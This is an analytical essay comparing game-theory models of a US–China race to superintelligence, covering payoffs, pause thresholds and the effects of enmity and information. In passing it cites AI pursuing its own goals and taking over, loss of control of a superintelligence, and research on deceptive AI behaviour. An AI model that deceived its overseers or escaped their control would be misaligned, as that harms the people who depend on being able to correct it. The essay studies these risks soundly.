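The fact that rivals can catch up with today's models is weaker evidence that they could catch up with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive, and if he is right, a rival might never get the chance to copy the result. But the winner would still have to use its lead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what good it is to reach AGI a year or two early and then stand by while others catch up. The obvious way to make a lead permanent is to disarm the rival, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* doubts that even an early superintelligence could do that to a nuclear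 power. Governments can isolate the systems that control their nuclear weapons from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation.

Winning is also worth less if the winner cannot control the AI it has built. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, notes that his plan for the government to take over the leading AI companies depends on AI staying controllable. It also finds that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened his optimism about safety.

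Governments could reduce the winner's advantage by sharing models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a country that was ahead could give its model to the other, and neither would gain a decisive military advantage. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses a mutual commitment to share but calls it a naive way to avoid a race. A country that won would have a strong reason to keep the model to itself, so each would have to trust the other to keep its promise when it had the most to gain by breaking it.

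### Unequal countries and different beliefs

The United States starts ahead of China. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He concludes that it could limit the computing power its companies use for research and still keep its lead, as long as it went on deploying AI. In his view, its main advantage is in computing power, where it leads by several years, while its lead in research is only a few months.

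In RAND's terms, Parrack thinks racing would add little to America's chance of winning. If it raised that chance from 90% to 95%, the gain would be 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, less than a cost of 1. That cost would put two equal countries in a prisoner's dilemma, but in this case the United States would be willing to hold back if China did. China may or may not be willing, since its own gain from racing could be larger or smaller.

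The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same costs and benefits. Suppose instead that Washington puts the cost at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3, and each knows what the other believes. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but its best response to a racing rival is to race, so both do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives a two-player example with the same pattern. Racing is dominant for only one player, but a mutual race is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual restraint. Convincing one government of the danger may therefore not prevent a race until the other is convinced too.

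There are some reasons to think China would slow down if the United States did. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, rejects the premise that China would keep going. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that talk of a race oversimplifies the two countries' different goals, and Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. A country with those priorities would see less advantage in winning and have less reason to exploit a rival's pause.

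If Graylin is right, the United States might do better to slow down first. This assumes that it could do so visibly and in a way it could not quickly reverse, and that China would then slow down too. Washington would be choosing between mutual restraint, worth 6 when c is 1, and a mutual race, worth 5, so it would gain by going first even though its own payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has tested this, and if China kept racing, the United States would get S, its worst result.

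### If caution delays AGI

In RAND's model, AGI is certain to arrive, and holding back changes only who builds it and how dangerous it is. Making its arrival uncertain would not change whether racing is the better choice, provided the probability is the same whatever the countries do. With a 50% chance of AGI, the gain and the loss from racing would both halve.

But caution may also postpone AGI and its medical and economic benefits. If the delay lowers each country's payoff by 2 when both hold back, R falls from 6 to 4. When c is 3, T is 4.6, which now exceeds R, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 1, each country gets 5 from a mutual race, which is more than it gets from mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock. The model leaves out this loss, so it may make restraint look easier than it is. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which the countries choose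 again each round until AGI arrives, which gives them more ways to sustain restraint.

### More than two racers

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (revised November 2026) extends the logic to any number of players. If racing is every player's best choice whatever the others do, then the only equilibrium is for everyone to race, even if they would all prefer universal restraint. When the players are identical, the converse is also true. If the only equilibrium is a universal race that everyone regrets, then racing must be each player's best choice whatever the others do.

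Extra players also make cooperation harder in a stag hunt. With c at 3, a country needed to be more than 53% confident that its rival would hold back, so at 70% confidence it holds back too. With a second rival that is just as trustworthy and decides independently, the chance that both hold back is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the gain from racing is still 1.6, the country now races, even though it trusts each rival as much as before.

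Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that Silicon Valley leaders often say they cannot slow down because of China, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. The heads of several rival companies called for restraint in September 2026, but Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

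Companies in one country can escape a prisoner's dilemma in a way that two countries cannot, because their government can set a rule for all of them and punish any that break it. To the extent that American companies are racing each other, the United States could slow them down without China's agreement. It would still have to decide how much of its lead over China to risk.

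## When would a country do better to stop, even alone?

A country whose rival has stopped does better to stop too if R is above T. If the rival is still racing, the country does better to stop only if S is above P. This condition is harder to meet, because stopping lets the rival go ahead. In recent models of a race to superintelligence, enough danger puts R above T, but the models differ on whether any amount would put S above P.

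### The simplest model

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post that rebuts Hunter Ash, models the race with three quantities. W is what a country gains by winning with an AI it can control. D is the harm to each country if the winner loses control, an outcome the post calls doom. Here q is the probability that the winner loses control, though in earlier examples it stood for confidence in the rival.

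A country gets −W if its rival wins the race and controls the resulting AI, assuming the winner takes everything it gains from the loser. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If both try, each has an even chance of winning, so W and −W cancel out on average and only the danger is left. Suppose W is 10 and D is 90.

| Outcome for the country | Formula | If q = 5% | If q = 20% |
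|---|---|---|---|
| R (neither builds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T (builds alone) | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −10 |
| P (both build) | −qD | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (only the rival builds) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −26 |

When q is 5% the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when q is 20% they are in a stag hunt. The game changes where T equals R, which happens at

q = W / (W + D)

With these numbers, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If doom were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. Ash thinks mutual deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. In this model, the threshold is 50% only if D equals W, meaning that losing control of a superintelligence is as bad as winning is good.

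The loser's payoff does not appear in the formula because a country cannot lose to a rival that stays out. Fear of defeat therefore gives it no reason to build if the rival holds back. (In the RAND model that fear does matter, because countries that hold back are still trying to build AGI.) But the loser's payoff does affect how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. When q is 20%, it must be more than 44% confident if defeat means a loss of 10, and more than 71% confident if defeat means a loss of 50. The game is still a stag hunt and mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but countries are less likely to reach it when they fear defeat more.

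If the rival is certain to build, the country should build too, because P exceeds S by (1 − q)W, which is positive for any q below 1. D appears in both payoffs and cancels out, like the shared cost in the RAND model, because the rival's AI poses the full danger whether or not the country builds.

Stopping can be a country's best choice whatever its rival does if the loser's AI can also escape control and cause a catastrophe, as the post's author told a reader who asked about such a game. Suppose that a loser's uncontrolled AI always causes one. Joining the race then adds a second chance of disaster, and the country does better to stay out when q × D is greater than W. In the example, that means q above about 11%. If a loser's uncontrolled AI caused a catastrophe only half the time, q would have to be above 22%. If it did so one time in ten, no value of q would be high enough.

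Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a race already under way, where each side chooses when to deploy its AGI and the second to deploy gets almost nothing. A company unsure about a new technology usually gains by waiting, because it avoids making an expensive mistake. Waiting gives no such protection if the rival's mistake would ruin both of them. Each side therefore deploys even when the expected result is negative, and Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region." A larger catastrophe expands this region, because it lowers the value of deploying without changing anyone's decision to deploy. Tan concludes that even smaller AI disasters would not stop the race.

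Tan proposes two remedies: making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the harm, and sharing the winner's prize. The first remedy is hard to apply to countries because no court could collect the damages.

### A model in which a cautious country can still win

Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer about stopping alone. Their model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. It uses five quantities:

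- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the frontrunner is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W.
- C is the cost to each country of an uncontrolled superintelligence, in units of a safe win. If C is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the result depends on who is ahead.
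- s, the safety level, is the probability that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for a country that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is about 2.718. If the countries are equal, Δ is 0 and each has a 50% chance. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^B. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and even odds become about 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of winning.

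The table shows what this means for two equal countries. Roussel and colleagues present their results as graphs. The percentages in the table and the thresholds that follow are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Country wins safely | Rival wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Country races alone | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Country pauses alone | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
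| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose W is 1, so that a safe loss is worth nothing. If the rival pauses, racing raises a country's chance of a safe win by 19.5 points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Pausing is better if C exceeds the ratio of the two, about 1.59. If the rival races, pausing lowers the country's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 points. Pausing is then better only if C exceeds about 8.86 (using unrounded figures).

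The frontrunner's general thresholds are as follows, where L is its chance of losing if both countries make the same choice.

If the rival pauses, pause when C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival races, pause when C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The laggard's thresholds are the same except that L is the laggard's own chance of losing, which is higher. For equal countries with s at 0.85, the formulas give these values:

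| | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Both thresholds fall when the winner's advantage shrinks, because the country has less to lose by coming second. They also fall when σ rises, because cutting corners then adds less to a country's chance of winning. σ is closer to a measure of luck, since one of the two countries always succeeds in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

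### The four worlds

Roussel and colleagues name four strategic worlds according to which pairs of choices are stable.

In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both countries race, even if both expect it to end badly. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. For equal countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, Preemption applies when C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86 is Trust, a stag hunt in which each country will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.86 is Safe Harmony, in which each pauses whatever the other does.

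The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the countries are unequal. The frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake.

A value of C can't be compared directly with the ratio of D to W in the LessWrong post, because zero means a world where nobody builds superintelligence in the post, but a safe loss in Roussel and colleagues' model when W is 1. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good in the post's terms, C is 4. Two equal countries that saw the danger this way would be in the world of Trust. For either to pause while the other raced, doom would have to be almost 19 times as bad as winning is good.

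### Why the models disagree about stopping alone

In this model, a country that pauses can still win, and its AI is safe if it does, so pausing alone lowers the total risk from 15% to 12.3%. If pausing guaranteed that the rival won, the risk would stay at 15% and racing would be better however large C is, as in the LessWrong post.

Roussel and colleagues use "pausing" in a mild sense, to mean a temporary halt to maximise safety. When both countries pause, one of them still ends up with a superintelligence under its control. The calculation is a good argument for running a slow, careful programme against a reckless rival. It is a much weaker argument for banning superintelligence outright while the rival carries on, because the country with the ban would have no chance of building it first.

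Such a ban could still benefit the country if a second project would add danger of its own, as in the reply to the LessWrong reader, or if the rival might stop too. In the example of equal countries with C at 4, if the rival will certainly race when the country does, stopping first is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival will follow is more than about one in six.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so regardless, because they think no rival is certain to race. They also think the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI in 2025, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. A country that starts to race may convince its rival that it has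 to race as well.

### How much depends on the 15% figure

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. They also cite an earlier survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these figures is 15%, and the share of researchers who see a 10% chance of disaster is not itself a probability of disaster. The surveys also covered AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous a country makes its AI by racing instead of pausing.

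In this model, a higher risk doesn't necessarily make pausing more attractive, because s sets both how dangerous a racing country's AI is and how much speed the country gains by racing. The middle columns of the table let both change with s, while the last two hold the speed advantage at B = 1.5 and change only the danger. All the figures are for equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Risk from racing | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival pauses, speed fixed | Rival races, speed fixed |
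|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 | 6.77 | 32.08 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 | 0.29 | 3.06 |

When the link holds, the more dangerous racing is, the larger C must be to justify pausing while a rival races. At a 30% risk, the rival has skipped so many precautions that the pausing country has only about a 5% chance of winning, so its caution achieves little. When the speed advantage is fixed, more danger instead makes pausing alone much easier to justify. Nobody has measured how much speed a country gains by giving up safety, so the value of 8.86 is an illustration, not an estimate.

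The model also assumes that a country that pauses faces no risk. If pausing only cut the risk from 15% to 5%, with the odds of winning unchanged, the two thresholds would rise from 1.59 to about 2.69 and from 8.86 to about 13.8.

### What the choice between racing and pausing leaves out

Governments can do more than race or pause. Roussel and colleagues defend those two options as a realistic picture of how policy works, but suggest adding a third, in which a country keeps developing AI with more attention to safety. They expect this third option to be rational only in a narrow range of conditions.

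Their formulas suggest that the third option could make a mutual pause harder to keep. Suppose C is 2 and the rival has paused. The country gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so it would keep the pause if those were its only choices. But hurrying slightly, at a 5% risk, raises its chance of winning to 62% and its payoff to 0.53. A country free to choose any degree of haste would match its rival's full pause only if C were at least 4, well above 1.59. An agreement that ruled out reckless racing but allowed small shortcuts might therefore break down.

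A country that refuses to stop can also try to make everyone's AI safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, support a country doing safety research on its own, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the model, giving a racing rival better safety methods would lower the risk even if the rival wins, which a pause cannot do.

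Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications: the countries choose once, they agree about C, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain summary of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they say that whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium hold today is "a separate question". They argue in the paper that governments and the public are coming to see the cost of losing control as higher, which would move the countries towards Trust.

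### Can the winner of a race lose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from what supporters of racing believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They then ask what else would follow if that were true, without estimating any probabilities.

A race to build superintelligence increases the danger of war. A superintelligence that could defeat a nuclear power would have to overcome its nuclear deterrent, and a country that saw this coming might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid that risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, which would be hard because the project needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might believe that they could still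 win, but only if the race were close, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Rivals will also keep up if they can steal the leader's work, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

A military advantage of that size would also make a loss of control more harmful and more likely. An AI that can defeat any army is a mortal threat to its own makers if they cannot control it. The leader could get that far ahead only if its AI improved too fast for rivals to keep pace, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

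A country that avoided both dangers would still face one at home. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their example, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it cooperates alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will, so they think checks on compliance could be far from perfect. However, they chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and their argument that even a mild preference for restraint is enough depends on defensive realism. If a country wants only to survive and its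 rival is not building a superintelligence, it has no reason to risk building one. If it also wants to dominate, whether it should take the risk depends on the balance of W and D.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the dangers outlast the race. They list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe:

- The AI pursues goals of its own and takes over.
- Someone uses a controllable AI to seize power.
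- A rival goes to war to prevent that.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until society breaks down.
- People hand over more and more decisions until they are no longer in charge.

Technical methods for making an AI do what its makers intend would remove only the first of the five risks. The other four also require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build, and a race leaves little time. If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

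They also argue that a race weakens the safety research that supporters of racing rely on. Much of that research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a test is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when the result is bad. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

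A decisive advantage may be hard to reach. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would have to build a large gap while its rivals tried to steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies in 2025 were at level two or three on a five-level scale of protection against theft, and that only level five could keep out the most capable states. Self-accelerating AI progress could open the gap anyway, but it would also make it less likely that anyone stayed in control of the result.

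To show what these points do to the game, they change the payoffs one at a time.

| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of a mutual race don't end the prisoner's dilemma, because T, the payoff for racing while the rival stops, is still above R, the payoff when both stop. Doubts about the decisive advantage make T and R equal, and only the benefits of cooperation turn the game into a stag hunt. The table may understate the case for restraint, since a country that raced alone would face some of the same dangers, which would lower T too. But in every row P, the payoff when both race, is above S, the payoff for stopping alone, so a country does better to race if its rival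 is sure to continue.

### Is a decisive lead worth a large risk?

Supporters of racing can accept most of these dangers and still think that losing would be worse. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead can reduce the danger, because a country that is well ahead can give up some of it to spend more time on safety. He thinks Washington could set up an international safety regime from that position.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs several things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime at that point, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

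Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational even for a country that cares only about survival. Washington is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. Stopping is therefore twice as likely as racing to lead to the worst outcome, so Washington builds.

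Stopping would be better for the United States if the chance of China going ahead were below 10%, and American restraint might help to lower that chance. Stopping could also be better if Chinese domination were less bad than extinction. Suppose domination is 40% as bad, and China has a 20% chance of going ahead and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control. Stopping is then as bad as a 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 9.2% chance of extinction, slightly better than the 10% chance from building.

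People have disagreed about that comparison since the first nuclear weapons. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Others later said "Better dead than Red." Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry that officials who reason that way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

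In Roussel and colleagues' model, with W at 1 and defeat worth 0, leaders who would rather die than be defeated give C a value below 0. That is below every threshold calculated above for equal countries, so they would race whatever an equally matched rival did. At a 15% risk, a country whose equally matched rival has paused should still race only if C is below 1.59, which means its leaders believe the drop from defeat to extinction is less than about 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. The drop to extinction is probably much larger than that, because a defeated country still has its people and may one day recover its independence. It would have to be almost nine times as large as the drop from victory to defeat before the same country should pause while its rival raced.

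## What changes when a country is ahead, behind or unsure of its rival?

Countries in a race are seldom equal, and each may misjudge the other's progress. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him and examines how beliefs about a rival affect the risks a country takes.

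### A race in which caution costs speed

Their study extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) of a race to create the first powerful AI. In that model, n teams compete. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

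A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if another team wins safely, where E stands for enmity. When E is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when E is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by giving up safety, so if µ is 10, differences in skill decide most races and giving up safety helps little. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being reckless.

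Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × E more to the team than letting a rival win. But the team also adds d to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

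s = µ / (n × E)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, E at 1 and µ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (1 + (n − 1)E), again capped at 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take risks.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must choose a safety level of s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ, instead of the (1 − E)s it gets by letting the leader win. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/E, so the leader sets s at Δ/E.

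The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. The first row is the starting case, and each other row changes one thing in it.

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, E = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (E = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill counts for half as much (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
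| Skill counts for twice as much (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Reducing enmity or giving skill more weight always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. With enmity (E) at 0.5 and the weight on skill (µ) at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

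### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, the risk in the table rises from left to right. A team that knows nothing about its own strength cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to gamble on cutting corners.

Learning rivals' strength adds a different danger, because even a very strong team cuts corners if another is close behind. When teams know only their own strength, a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 makes it a quarter as likely that two teams are both weak, but only about half as likely that they are close. The risk therefore falls from 33% to 8% when teams know only their own strength (the middle column), but only from 42% to 23% when everyone's strength is public (the last column).

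Publicity can still be safer than secrecy if the teams are not bitter rivals and skill counts for little. With E and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust as one way to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy makes this harder.

These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues drop. In their model of two countries, a higher score only makes victory more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much more likely. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

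More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because countries have reason to give up a lot of safety for a little speed. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two countries that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. In an example with high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters so much that even close rivals gain little from haste, and openness discourages weak laggards from gambling. Countries that know nothing about their own capability are still at least as safe as countries that know only their own.

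Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States greatly increased its spending and kept its results secret. In 1945 it carried out the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more dangerous as the route to victory became clearer.

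They also use the missile race of the 1950s to show what false beliefs can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States learned that year that it was ahead, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. A mistaken fear of being behind can explain why the build-up began, but not most of its size.

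In game-theory models, both countries choose less safety if the loser's project can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. A country also becomes less careful when its rival fears a disaster less than it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disasters more than autocracies do. If so, a democracy would take more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy, even if it saw the danger the same way in both cases.

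### When a laggard gambles

In these models, each country makes one choice and then the race is over. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which countries learn over time. Two states start with different levels of knowledge about a technology, and each has a chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level can deploy the technology without risk.

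In this model, a tie can be safer than one country being behind. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it at once, because it may not get another chance. If it had already caught up, it could get the same power from a version it understood better, so the risk would be lower. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to be worth trying, the laggard waits. In that case, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because it gives the laggard something worth deploying.

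When two countries are level, even a small chance of ending the race can be enough for them to risk a disaster. Suppose losing is half as bad as a disaster, and both countries would otherwise wait until one of them mastered the technology. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, each country's even chance of losing the race gives it an average loss of 0.25. An early attempt with a 4% chance of ending the race reduces that loss by 0.01, which equals the average loss from a 1% risk of disaster. A country would therefore accept a 1% risk of disaster for any attempt with a better than 4% chance of ending the race.

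Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. Neither country ever uses the most powerful version if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, both use it if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, both use it at every stage. Research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster. Improvements below 17% reduce the danger, because the countries are already taking the greatest risk they can.

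Bitter rivals will deploy the most powerful version of an AI at higher levels of risk, so safety research is more likely to help them. Giving a rival better safety methods helps most when it would have deployed its most dangerous AI anyway, but a small improvement may do harm if fear of an accident was holding the rival back.

In all three models, more enmity never makes the race safer. Their results for close races differ because they make different assumptions about the effect of a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest lead decides the race, so both sides are under pressure to cut corners when they can see they are nearly tied. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which weakens that pressure. Stafford and colleagues let a country wait and learn, so a laggard that draws level has something to lose by being reckless. Which model fits AI best depends on whether a country that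 is slightly behind expects to have time to catch up.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their choices also depended on whether their opponent had just played safe. The laggard has the same incentive in Roussel and colleagues' world of Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. However, the players in the experiment were individuals, and governments may behave differently.

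### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask which strategies would spread among developers who copy whoever is doing best rather than work out a best response. The developers race in pairs over many rounds, earning some income in each round and a large prize at the end. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Precautions cost money and time. A developer that skips them works faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and in each round its unsafe work may be found out and earn nothing.

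In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 2 for each round a safe developer would need to reach it, and an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize and get 1 each. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, unless it suffers a setback. The payoffs below follow from the paper's formulas but leave out the small income from each round. The letters mean the same as before, with safe development as cooperation.

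| Chance of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Which habit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Safety is better for developers as a group when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/v, where v is the unsafe developer's speed. Safe habits tend to spread only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3v). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers would all do better if all were safe, but copying the most successful developers leads them to be unsafe. At 70%, for example, a developer that meets safe and unsafe opponents equally often averages 0.5 by playing safe and about 0.68 by playing unsafe.

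Regulation helps in this middle range. Above 78%, developers tend to become safe without regulation, and below 33%, it would stop them from taking risks that benefit them all. The middle range grows as more developers join the race, because the chance rises that at least one of them will be unsafe and take the prize.

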